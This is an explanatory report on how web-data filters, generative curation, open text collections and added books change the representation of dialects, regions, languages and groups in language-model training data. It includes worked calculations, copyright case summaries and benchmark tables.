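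A filter's scores depend on its method as well as its trusted source. The last two filters in the table were both trained on Wikipedia, but their average scores by topic had a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity filter's scores were much closer to those of a language identifier, with a correlation of 0.86. For example, it gave low scores to shops' product lists, which contain few ordinary sentences.

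Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even within the same topic, so informal writing is evidently not always at a disadvantage. The researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Simple rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, which check things like page length and repetition, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages.

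A site's location mattered most for language identification. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page if its site was linked to Eastern Asia rather than Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian sites advertise industrial products. But all four language identifiers still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. Some pages also contained a Chinese translation of the English text, and others contained names that the identifiers misidentified as another language. A country's scores were not significantly related to its GDP.

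These tests have two important limits. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, whereas developers use several in a row. They also started with pages that one language identifier had already classified as probably English, so the full effect on English from Asia may be larger.

A filter's choice of sites can also change how a corpus portrays people. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jews or Arabs. The share of positive words was 73.2% near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. A model trained on C4 also associated good things with Jews more often than with Arabs, although the researchers stress that they did not show that the text caused this. If the text did cause it, a filter that favoured one newspaper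 over another could alter the model's bias without changing any group's share of the pages.

### Do newer filters have the same preferences?

Nobody seems to have repeated these audits by dialect, region or identity on the filters that developers use now. A classifier trained on educational ratings also favours some subjects, so it probably favours some occupations too. It might score a plumber's plainly written guide higher than a Wikipedia classifier would, and a diary or a local news report lower. These are guesses, but a developer could test them easily, because Lucy and colleagues released their dataset and Hugging Face released its classifier. There is more direct evidence for image-text models. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 of them in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* and found that more elaborate filtering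 was associated with higher measured bias.

Filtering is useful because it removes spam and abuse and improves models' benchmark scores. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that heavy filtering in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another web corpus, produced significant benchmark gains but removed 90% of the data. A developer who wants a capable model will not give up those gains solely because the filter favors pages by game developers over pages by home inspectors.

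But developers may not have to discard nearly so much. Su and colleagues combined several quality classifiers, so that a page one classifier scores low can survive if another scores it high. They also stopped applying simple filtering rules to text that the classifiers had scored highly. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* reports that models trained on the full corpus matched DCLM-trained models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The corpus contains four times as much distinct human-written text as DCLM. Models trained on its best part beat the DCLM-trained models by 5.6 points. Combining classifiers probably also evens out some of their biases, though nobody seems to have checked.

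The developers of the open model Marin also avoid a single cut-off. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how they sort text into 40 topics and five quality bands, then sample each of the 200 combinations at its own rate. They reason that some low-quality text is useful because a model will encounter messy text in use. However, they set the rates by predicting benchmark scores, so a group that the benchmarks don't cover could still be underrepresented.

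Benchmark gains from filtering can also be misleading. *Gaperon* (Godey et al., 2026) found that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination, meaning that test questions make up a larger share of the filtered corpus. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model having already seen the questions in training.

Even a real gain depends on what the developer wants the model to predict well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advancement or Acceleration?* that filtering can improve the final result only when the unfiltered data differs from the target text, though it can speed up learning even when the two match. A filter that drops a dialect may well look like an improvement if the target is a set of English exam questions, but it may look harmful if the target includes text from speakers of that dialect.

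### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

In *generative curation*, a language model writes the training text or decides which pages to keep, following plain-language instructions. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) introduced a system that replaces both text extraction and filtering. A large model receives a page's raw HTML and a description of useful training data, then either turns the page into training text or discards it.

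From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models trained on those tokens scored up to 12.9% lower in *bits per byte*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Running a large model on every page would take too much compute, so three small models were trained to imitate it and then used to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens.

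Keeping more pages gives pages from minority groups a better chance of surviving, but Liang reports results for yield and prediction, not for whose pages survive. The small models' 94.6% agreement with the large model on which pages to keep doesn't show this either. If a group makes up 2% of the pages, the small models could disagree with the large model on every one of them and still agree on 94.6% of pages overall. Calculating agreement and bits per byte separately for each group would be much more informative.

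Unlike ordinary filters, rewriting can remove a dialect from a page while keeping the page. If a model turns a blog post in African American English into standard English, a count of websites will still include the author's site but won't show that the dialect was lost. *Recycling the Web* (2025) has a model rewrite pages of moderate quality, then selects the best of the new versions. The rewritten text was more diverse than text from a rival rewriting method, but that kind of diversity doesn't guarantee that dialects survive.

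Rewriting could replace the blocklist. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) uses models to transform datasets that contain private information and other undesirable content. A model could similarly edit one offensive sentence out of a medical article that a blocklist would remove entirely.

Some researchers want to repeat the process, with each model curating the training data for the next. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) argues for trying this and cites a theoretical result that models trained repeatedly on their own selected outputs converge on whatever the selection rewards. A small preference for standard English could then grow with every round. Adding new web text each time would probably slow that growth.

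### Comparing each group's share before and after a filter

A developer can test any of these methods by comparing how often different groups' pages survive. Let s be a group's share of the pages before a filter, p the proportion of its pages that pass, and q the proportion of all other pages that pass. The group's share afterwards is

s′ = s·p / (s·p + (1 − s)·q)

If a group makes up 2% of the pages, and 15% of its pages pass the cleaning steps compared with 30% of other pages, its new share is 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.294), or about 1%. The ratio of the two pass rates, p/q, is 0.5, and a small group's share is multiplied by roughly this ratio.

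If we measure only the start and end of the cleaning process, we can't tell which filter is responsible. In this made-up example, a million pages go through three steps, and the overall pass rates are again 15% and 30%.

| After this step | Group's pages | Other pages | p/q for this step | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 20,000 | 980,000 | | 2.00% |
| Language identification | 16,000 | 940,800 | 0.83 | 1.67% |
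| Blocklist and simple rules | 6,000 | 588,000 | 0.60 | 1.01% |
| Quality classifier | 3,000 | 294,000 | 1.00 | 1.01% |

The quality classifier removes half of the group's remaining pages but doesn't change its share. Most of the damage comes from the blocklist and the rules, so the developer should fix those. The three ratios multiply to 0.5, but multiplying them is valid only if the developer measures each step on the pages that survived the previous ones, because two filters may remove the same pages.

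The count should begin with raw pages, because Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that the program that extracts text from HTML also affects which pages later survive. The developer also needs a way to identify the group's pages without relying on the filters, such as a list of its websites or the owners' descriptions of themselves. For a small group, it is easier to sample its pages separately than to draw a random sample of all pages. Estimating a pass rate of 15% to within two percentage points takes about 1,200 of the group's pages, and if the group accounts for 2% of all pages, the developer would need some 60,000 random pages to find them. For a method that rewrites text, the developer should label both the original page and the new version to see whether the dialect or viewpoint is still there.

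A fair filter can also produce a low ratio. Suppose half of the group's pages are machine-translated spam and pages outside the group contain no spam. A filter that removes all the spam and keeps 30% of everything else would also pass the group at 15%. People who know the community should read a sample of the removed pages to tell whether the filter is unfair. The developer can also compare pages of similar length and topic, as Lucy and colleagues did, and should repeat the calculation with tokens, since C4's blocklist removed a far larger share of the text than of the documents.

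If the removed pages turn out to be good, the developer would do better to correct the faulty rule, or to rank the group's pages only against each other and keep the best 30%. This restores the group's share to 2% with 6,000 different pages. Using each of the 3,000 remaining pages twice would also restore the share, but those pages may be the ones that least resemble the rest of the group's writing.

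## Finding curated data to compare with and to add

To repair a filter, a developer only has to restore the share of the data that a group had before filtering. Deciding what that original share should have been requires a reference distribution, and reaching it may require more text than the crawl contains. The same data is rarely useful both as a reference and as added training text. A population census can serve as a reference but contains no text to train on. A library of Victorian novels contains billions of words but doesn't represent well what people write or think today.

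### Choosing a reference distribution

No complete record of human writing exists, so a developer can't compare a corpus with everything people have written. Most writing stays in letters, messages and office files. Library catalogues count titles, not words, and cover some countries much better than others. Even very large collections can have little in common. *Common Corpus* (2026), by Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, describes two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. When they compared it with the thousand largest domains in the web corpus FineWeb, less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domain names overlapped.

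A developer therefore has to choose which population the data should represent, and each choice has its own bias. Counting speakers gives everyone equal weight, including people who never write. Counting readers favours popular material, as in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's comparison with the sites that Chrome users visit most. Counting published works favours countries with many universities and publishers, and counting web pages favours sites that generate pages automatically.

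English made up 40.6% of Common Crawl's pages in July 2026. Whether that is too much depends on the reference:

| Reference | English share of the reference | Crawl share divided by reference share |
|---|---|---|
| First-language speakers | 4.7% | 8.6 |
| All speakers | 18% | 2.3 |
| Websites (W3Techs) | 49.6% | 0.82 |
| Openly licensed scientific documents | 85% | 0.48 |

The first row assumes about 390 million native speakers, and the last uses the science collection in Common Corpus. All four ratios describe the same crawl, but a developer who compares it with native speakers would want to cut the English text by more than half, while one who compares it with scientific publishing would want to double it.

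It's best to choose the reference before measuring anything. For a general assistant, the number of speakers is probably the fairest reference for languages. Headcounts work less well for opinions, because a survey counts each person once, while a corpus counts tokens. If 5% of a population holds some view but writes half of the posts on the subject, the view's share of those posts in a perfectly faithful copy of the web would be ten times its share in a survey.

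The labels are uncertain too. When two people marked whether training documents supported or opposed various policies, Ceron and colleagues found that their agreement averaged 0.655, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.48 to 0.89 by issue. A news outlet's rating can change while the outlet stays the same, as happened to Voice of America. For small languages, a second annotator may not be available, and most lines in CommonLID had only one.

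In *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues describe the public part of the training data for GPT-NL, a state-funded Dutch language model. They warn that a language filter may score Dutch dialects as "less Dutch" and remove them. For each source, reviewers therefore read examples from just above and below the filters' cut-offs and adjusted the cut-offs accordingly. Reviewers must know the language well, and such people are hardest to find for the languages where automatic labels are least accurate.

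### Wikipedia as a stand-in

People often use Wikipedia as the reference because they have nothing better. OpenAI included it in the trusted text for GPT-3's quality filter, and Li and colleagues checked models' answers about disputed territories against it. Wikipedia is free to download, covers a wide range of subjects and has editors who argue over sources. But it contains only encyclopedia writing, with hardly any dialogue, personal opinion or practical advice.

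Wikipedia's coverage of people is also lopsided. About a fifth of the biographies in the English edition are of women, according to Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes new biographies of women. Articles need published sources, so anyone whom newspapers and publishers ignored is hard to write about, and knowledge passed on by word of mouth rarely qualifies.

The size of a language's Wikipedia can be a badly misleading measure of how much its speakers write. Cebuano, a Philippine language with roughly 20 million speakers, has more Wikipedia articles than Italian. It also has 6.1 million documents in Common Corpus, 29 times as many as Hindi, but they average only 98 words, compared with 606 for Hindi. Nearly all of the Cebuano documents are probably Wikipedia articles, most of which a Swedish programmer's bot generated from databases of places and species.

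Comparing with curated data can also be circular. If a developer keeps the web pages that most resemble Wikipedia, the filtered data will compare well with Wikipedia, no matter what the filter removed.

Wikipedia's licence requires anyone who adapts its text to share the result on the same terms, and it is not yet legally settled whether a language model counts as an adaptation. Van Oort and colleagues assumed that it might. They wanted companies to be able to use their corpus commercially without this condition, so they left Wikipedia out and instead used sentences generated from Wikidata, a database of facts with no such restriction.

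### Rights to books and news

Most modern books and news articles are under copyright. In the United States, the doctrine of *fair use* allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copier turns the work into something new and whether the copying harms the market for the original. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), American courts had not settled how fair use applies to AI training as of 5 November 2026.

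The most expensive case so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The company settled. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 to a payment of $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

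Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that he called Meta's use of thirteen authors' books highly transformative, and that the authors had offered no evidence of harm to their market. Authors with better evidence might therefore win a similar case. MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked Chhabria in June 2026 to let them appeal.

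The first federal appeals court ruling went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used thousands of headnotes, short summaries of points of law from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, to train a competing legal search engine. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The court also held that the headnotes are copyrightable, which Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls a mistake.

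Ross's search engine found existing court opinions and did not generate text. The court stressed this difference from generative AI, but lawyers expect litigants in the pending AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling is a warning to anyone who wants to train on a competitor's curated summaries.

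For news, the case to watch is the suit by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a ruling in November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The Justice Department has sided with the companies on fair use (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). Rights holders filed eight new AI copyright suits in November 2026 alone (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

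European law instead lets developers mine text that is lawfully available online unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable way. Van Oort and colleagues point out that no available crawler recognises every form of opt-out with an acceptable error rate, so obeying robots.txt may not be enough to comply.

An American developer can currently cite two district court rulings in favour of training on books, but neither binds other courts. *Bartz* also shows that a company can win on the question of training and still pay a large sum over how it got its copies. Public-domain and openly licensed text avoids most of this risk, so the collections compared below consist of it.

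### What permission would cost

The Anthropic settlement, at $3,000 per book, gives a rough idea of what licensing modern books could cost. Langlais and colleagues measured 1.33 tokens per English word for their tokenizer, so a book of 100,000 words comes to about 133,000 tokens. A developer who wanted 100 billion tokens would need about 750,000 books, which would cost around $2.3 billion at the settlement's rate. Licences might be much cheaper, because the settlement compensated authors for past piracy, but even at a tenth of the price, few developers outside the largest companies could afford them.

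Law professor Matthew Sag argues that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026). He wrote the brief in support of fair use in the OpenAI litigation. For the whole web he is probably right, because tracing the owner of most pages would cost more than the page is worth.

Licensing the press of one small country is more realistic. GPT-NL got about 25 billion Dutch tokens, about 40% of its Dutch text, through agreements with a national consortium of news publishers and other partners. These agreements supply recent news, which its public corpus mostly lacks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that web corpora are losing such news as accurate outlets block crawlers. But the project will publish only metadata about the licensed text, so outsiders can't check the text for political or regional skew.

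### Scanning errors

Old books and newspapers are often free to use but exist only as paper or page images. *Optical character recognition* (OCR) turns an image into text, and it makes mistakes with worn type, unusual fonts and newspaper columns. Small error rates add up quickly. If a program misreads a share e of all letters, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets a word of n letters right is

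P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With 1% of letters wrong, about 6% of six-letter words contain an error. With 5% wrong, about 26% do.

Langlais and colleagues built several tools to find and correct OCR errors. The fastest, OCRoscope, looks for short sequences that the language identifier CLD2 doesn't recognise. A slower model labels individual errors, and another, OCRonos, corrects the text. The developers say that OCRonos rarely changes correct words, but that it may rewrite badly damaged passages instead of just correcting the errors.

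Tools like these could remove the text that a developer wants to add. CLD2 doesn't recognise Sardinian, for example, so OCRoscope might classify a clean page of Sardinian as a bad scan. A correction model could also turn a regional spelling into the standard one. Before applying such a tool to a minority language, a developer should have a speaker compare some pages before and after correction.

### Missing licences and other metadata

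Many websites permit reuse through a Creative Commons licence, but a program can't easily tell what the licence applies to. A notice at the foot of a page may cover only the icons. The GPT-NL team helped build a corpus called C5, which records where each licence notice appears on a page and whether the notices conflict. C5 contains 149 billion tokens, including duplicates, in eight languages from seven Common Crawl crawls, and 2.76 billion of those tokens are Dutch.

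Van Oort and colleagues wanted no false positives. They removed text whose licence wasn't permissive enough, kept only pages with the notice in the header or footer, and then checked the licences of the largest domains by hand, keeping only those they could verify. This left about 0.04 billion Dutch tokens, or 1.5%. Some of the removed text, such as Wikipedia, had the wrong kind of licence. But the manual check covered only domains with more than 250,000 words, so every smaller site was dropped, however clear its licence.

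Metadata about authors is even scarcer. Common Corpus records each document's date, language, licence and the institution that published or collected it, but has no field for an author's gender, region or dialect. For most groups, a developer therefore can't calculate pᵢ(g), the group's share of a source, and so can't use the mixture formula to predict the effect of adding that source.

The language labels also need checking. The corpus lists Spanish and Castilian separately, though they are the same language. It also lists 1.42 billion tokens of Haitian Creole, more than for Turkish and three times as many as for Hindi. That would be surprising, since Haitian Creole is rare even on Haitian websites. The labels come from the language identifier fastText, which may have mistaken badly scanned French for Creole. Someone who reads Creole could probably settle the question in an afternoon by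 looking at a few hundred random documents labeled Creole.

### Where there is too little text

Open collections are large for languages whose governments and libraries have digitised a lot, and the number of speakers matters little. Common Corpus has 36.0 billion tokens of Latin and 0.46 billion of Hindi. Malta has only about half a million people, but the corpus has nearly eight times as much Maltese as Hindi, probably because the European Union publishes its laws in Maltese. Tamil, Tagalog and Kinyarwanda aren't among the fifty languages with the most text in the corpus, so each has less than 0.35 billion tokens.

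This is partly because Langlais and colleagues collected heritage texts only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, where they could apply the copyright rules with some confidence. Indian libraries may hold a great deal of old Hindi and Tamil print, but someone would have to scan it, check its copyright under Indian law and correct the results with OCR tools that work for those scripts.

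Developers can also create text. The GPT-NL team translated English and Spanish YouTube transcripts into Dutch, producing 6.2 billion tokens, and turned Wikidata entries into 1.3 billion tokens of Dutch sentences. These two sources make up about a fifth of the Dutch in the public corpus. This text narrows the gap in token count and teaches a model Dutch words and grammar, but it adds nothing that a Dutch speaker chose to say. A translated American video still has an American's opinions and examples.

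### Four open collections

Four of the larger collections differ a good deal in what they could add to a web corpus. Common Pile, by Kandpal and colleagues, and Institutional Books are two of them, both released in 2025. Institutional Books contains 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library.

| Collection | Tokens | Languages | Period | Main kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion | English 48%; nine languages with over 10 billion tokens | 16th century to today | old books and newspapers 44%, government 20%, code 14%, science 14% |
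| Common Pile | 1 trillion | English | largely recent | mixed, including some web pages |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 523 billion | Dutch 7%, English 40%, German and Danish 9%, the rest code | old books, recent official papers | council and court documents, old books, science, code |
| Institutional Books | 242 billion | over 250 | mostly 19th and 20th centuries | library books |

These collections overlap, so their totals can't be added together. For example, most of the English text and all of the code in the GPT-NL corpus come from Common Corpus.

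The collections are also small beside current web corpora, which have grown from C4's 156 billion tokens to 8.14 trillion in the cleaned web pool for Olmo 3 and 17.1 trillion in Atlantic-CC, more than eight times as many as in Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues report that recent models with published figures were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, and say that Common Corpus alone is large enough only for small models. It is useful as a supplement because its text is mostly absent from web corpora.

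Old text brings its own skew. Copyright lasts for decades after an author's death, so collections of public-domain books largely stop in the early twentieth century. At least three quarters of the English text in the GPT-NL corpus comes from public-domain books and historical American newspapers. The Dutch text in Common Corpus is mostly about 140 years old, and both the language and what its speakers consider acceptable to print have changed a lot since then.

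Both teams knew their old sources contained offensive content. Langlais and colleagues trained a classifier to find it. Van Oort and colleagues chose moderated sources, hoping to reduce harmful bias. They still kept some archives with a lot of harmful material, because those archives also hold much of Dutch history. The project generally repeats riskier sources less often in training.

The newer Dutch text has a different slant, toward official documents. Papers from councils, ministries, parliament and the courts make up almost two thirds of the public corpus's Dutch. A developer could use it to fix a shortage of Dutch, but would get far more text about zoning decisions than about daily life. Some council papers appear in several sources, and the team didn't remove duplicates across them, so there is less distinct text than the token count suggests.

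Models trained on open text do fairly well for their size. Langlais and colleagues trained two models on Common Corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and compared them with models of similar size on three multilingual tests. Each question has two options, so a random guess is right half the time. MultiBLiMP tests grammar. In XStoryCloze, the model picks the right ending to a story, and in XCOPA, it picks the likelier cause or effect of an event.

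| Test | Common Corpus, 350M | Gemma 3, 270M | Common Corpus, 1.2B | Gemma 3, 1B | OLMo, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP | 77.4% | 76.2% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 69.9% |
| XStoryCloze | 50.9% | 53.3% | 52.6% | 59.4% | 51.7% |
| XCOPA | 53.3% | 54.4% | 54.1% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

The researchers call the performance comparable, which is true for grammar. On the other two tests, their larger model scores only 3 or 4 points above guessing, while Google's Gemma 3 scores more than 9 points above guessing. OLMo does worst of the three larger models, but its developers trained it mainly on English. The models also differ in architecture and training length, so the data may not explain all of the gap.

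Kandpal and colleagues trained larger models, with 7 billion parameters, on Common Pile. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which are now several generations old. The results are reassuring about the quality of open text for a developer who wants to add it to a web corpus. But they measure the ability of models trained without an ordinary web crawl, so they don't show whether adding the same text to a web corpus would make a model less biased.

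## Adding books

Developers trained language models on books before most of them used Common Crawl. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of free e-books. Books can supply text that a crawl lacks, but every book collection has its own skews, and adding one can move a mixture further from its target.

### What books have that web pages lack

Books differ from web pages most clearly in length. The Harvard volumes in Institutional Books average about 246,000 tokens, while the average document in C4 has about 430. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) suggests using the volumes to train models on long texts, which models tend to handle poorly. But developers cut training text into windows of a fixed size, and a model learns long-range connections only if the windows are long. Windows of 512 tokens would split an average Harvard volume into about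 480 fragments.

Many published books have also had an editor. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared the sources in the Pile and found that books were the longest and most readable documents and had some of the highest quality scores. These scores are partly circular, because they came from a classifier trained with books as examples of good text. Books also had the most profanity, sexual content and toxic language, according to a classifier trained on online comments.

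Older books contain vocabulary, arguments and everyday detail from long before the web, and novels supply fiction. Langlais and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which over 30% of requests were for creative writing such as stories, role-play or poetry. They add that creative writing is rare in training data drawn mostly from the web. Johnson and colleagues point out that a mixture that gives books little weight may contain less narrative.

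For some languages, books are among the largest sources of text. The National Library of Norway has digitised almost every book in Norwegian. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) obtained 18.1 billion words of copyrighted books, mostly from the library's collection. The two web corpora they used supplied 28.2 billion words, some of them in Danish, Swedish and other languages.

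### Experiments that remove or add books

Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and trained nine models with 1.5 billion parameters on about 185 billion tokens each, leaving out a different group each time. They then trained the models further on question answering and evaluated them on 27 tests. Leaving out books, which made up 7% of the data, lowered the average score by 2.7% compared with a model trained on all the sources. The only larger drop, 4.8%, came from leaving out Common Crawl, which made up 27% of the data.

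Long connected text can't explain much of this benefit, because these models read only 512 tokens at a time. Longpre and colleagues credit the variety and quality of the text. The results are also noisy because there was only one model per mixture. On questions about books, the model that had seen no books scored 1.0% higher than the full model. Eight of the nine removals raised the score on these questions, so the full model probably happened to do badly on them.

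In the same experiment, models trained without books scored 6.2% lower overall for toxic writing. About two thirds of this drop comes from a test with prompts about gender, race and religion, where the average rate of toxic continuations fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The margins of error were 0.7 and 0.8, so there may have been no real change. Longpre and colleagues call this test a measure of representational bias, but it averages toxicity over all groups. A model that wrote a lot of toxic text about one religion could get the same score as a model that wrote a little about every group. The result is weak evidence that books make a model more toxic, and doesn't show whether they make it treat groups less equally.

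De la Rosa and colleagues tested the effect of books and newspapers on Norwegian models with 7 billion parameters. They trained two models from scratch on about 270 billion tokens each. The base model's data was 40 billion words of public web text, older books and other freely available material. The other model's data totaled 82 billion words because it also included copyrighted books and newspapers, along with more foreign text to keep the languages in proportion. Its combined score on nine skills was 6.7% higher. When they started from the existing model Mistral 7B instead, the same additions raised the score by only 0.6%. They suggest that Mistral had already seen either enough text or similar books.

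To separate the effects of different kinds of text, they continued training the base model on one kind at a time, for about 42 billion tokens. In the table, the total is the sum of nine skill scores out of 100, and the last column shows one of them.

| Text in the extra training | Words (billions) | Total score | Change from base | Fairness and truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 414.0 | | 53.5 |
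| All copyrighted books | 18.1 | 427.3 | +3.2% | 55.2 |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | 427.4 | +3.2% | 56.5 |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | 408.2 | −1.4% | 48.0 |
| Books written in Norwegian | 13.4 | 427.9 | +3.4% | 55.4 |
| Translated books | 4.7 | 409.5 | −1.1% | 48.2 |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | 440.4 | +6.4% | 48.0 |

The base model didn't get an equal amount of extra training on its old data, so longer training may explain some of the gains. The comparison between fiction and nonfiction is fairer because both models trained for the same number of extra steps. But there was less than half as much fiction, so the fiction model trained on each book more than twice as often. The one clear benefit of fiction was that the model's writing became more varied.

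The last column is the study's closest measure of bias, and it doesn't follow overall ability. Newspapers raised the total the most but lowered the fairness and truthfulness score by 5.5 points. But that score combines a test for bias about race, religion, gender and other attributes with a test of whether the model repeats common misconceptions. Nonfiction may have corrected some misconceptions without making the model fairer.

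The effect also changes direction between experiments. Adding the copyrighted text lowered this score from 53.5 to 51.0 in the models trained from scratch, but raised it from 51.3 to 54.6 in those that started from Mistral. On this evidence, nonfiction is likely to improve a Norwegian model's abilities, but the effect of books on its biases is unpredictable.

Two newer studies measure only ability. *Stacked from One* (2026) compares further training with and without Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books no longer on public sites. The model trained without Books3 was worse at predicting text. But one of the three test sets consists of old books, so some decline is unsurprising.

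Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took the opposite approach and trained a model almost entirely on old books. They trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on about 140 billion tokens, or 2.6 passes over 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Over 99% of this text came from the Harvard and British Library collections. The other two models in the table were trained on later text.

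| Test (a random guess scores 25%) | TypewriterLM, 7.24B | GPT-2 XL, 1.55B | Talkie-1930, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.3% | 50.8% | 55.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 27.9% | 28.2% | 35.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 36.1% | 48.8% | 49.8% |

GPT-2 XL is about a fifth of TypewriterLM's size and was trained on web pages up to 2019, yet it did better on two of the tests and about equally well on the third. The tests are modern, which puts a model trained on text up to 1913 at a disadvantage. Talkie-1930 has more parameters than TypewriterLM and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text up to 1930, so old text can give better results than TypewriterLM's. But old books work better as an addition to web text than as a replacement for it.

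### Which books end up in a collection

BookCorpus is one of the best-documented skewed book collections. Its creators downloaded free e-books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a self-publishing site. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) later found that only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were distinct. Romance made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the whole site in 2021. The collection had 600 entries in a vampire category and hardly any nonfiction.

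Bandy and Vincent worry that a model could pick up gender stereotypes from the romance novels, though they didn't train one to test this. One of the books is tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords.

A selection rule that seems neutral can also change which subjects dominate. Smashwords listed 2,671 books about Christianity and 1,305 about Islam. A newer version of BookCorpus, which also contains only free books from the site, has 154 about Christianity and 229 about Islam. A developer who knew only the figures for the whole site would have been wrong about which religion had more books in the dataset. The counts are by subject, so they can't be used to judge which religion the books favour.

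A few prolific writers can dominate a collection too. Among the free books on Smashwords, the top 10% of authors wrote 59% of the words.

Large library collections have different skews. Cargnelutti and colleagues found usable publication dates for about two thirds of the Harvard volumes, and 89% of those dated from 1820 to 1920. English accounts for 44% of the text, German for 17% and French for 14%, and there is more Latin than Spanish. The largest subjects are literature, law, philosophy and religion, and science. A classifier run only on the catalogue entries assigned nearly four times as many volumes to the history of the Americas as to the history of the rest of the world.

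These proportions reflect what one American university bought and kept, and what publishers were willing to print. Nineteenth-century publishers printed far less by women, labourers and colonised peoples than by educated men in Europe and North America. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that the books contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. Adding these books could therefore increase the share of text about a group, with most of the new text written by outsiders.

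The age of the text may also affect a model's ability. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text from different years and found that the models did slightly worse on test material from earlier or later years, even after further training on material from the same years as the test. Those gaps were a few years long, so we can't infer from them how much harm century-old books would do, especially in a mixture with plenty of recent text.

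### An example with American and British spelling

Suppose a developer wants to even out American and British spelling and decides to add books. In the figures from Nayeem and Rafiei, American forms make up 75.1% of the marked spellings in C4 and 86.8% in BookCorpus. For a mixture of 90% C4 and 10% BookCorpus, the American share is

0.9 × 75.1% + 0.1 × 86.8% ≈ 76.3%

The mixture is now slightly further from an even split than C4 was alone.

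This calculation assumes that both sources use the marked words equally often. If novels use them twice as often as web pages do, BookCorpus counts double and the result is (0.9 × 75.1% + 0.2 × 86.8%) / 1.1, or about 77.2%. If novels use them half as often, the result is about 75.7%. The assumption affects only the size of the increase, because any weighted average of 75.1% and 86.8% is above 75.1%.

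BookCorpus consists mostly of novels, so its spelling may not be typical of books in general. It also has only 1.28 billion tokens. For it to make up 10% of a mixture that uses C4 once, the model would have to train on it about 14 times, which is probably too much repetition to be useful.

A developer can instead narrow a particular gap by choosing books that fill it. If 20% of the marked spellings in a collection from British publishers were American, the same 10% weight would lower the American share to 69.6%. An even split would require a weight of about 46%, which few developers would accept just to change the spelling.

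Much less text is enough to make a difference for an under-served language. If a language makes up 0.05% of the web text and the developer gives books in that language a weight of 1%, its share rises to about 1.05%, or 21 times as much. In a mixture of a trillion tokens, that would take 10 billion tokens of books. Norway has enough, although de la Rosa and colleagues had permission to use the copyrighted books only for research. Most languages have far less. Even in the Harvard collection, only 17 languages have more than a billion tokens each.

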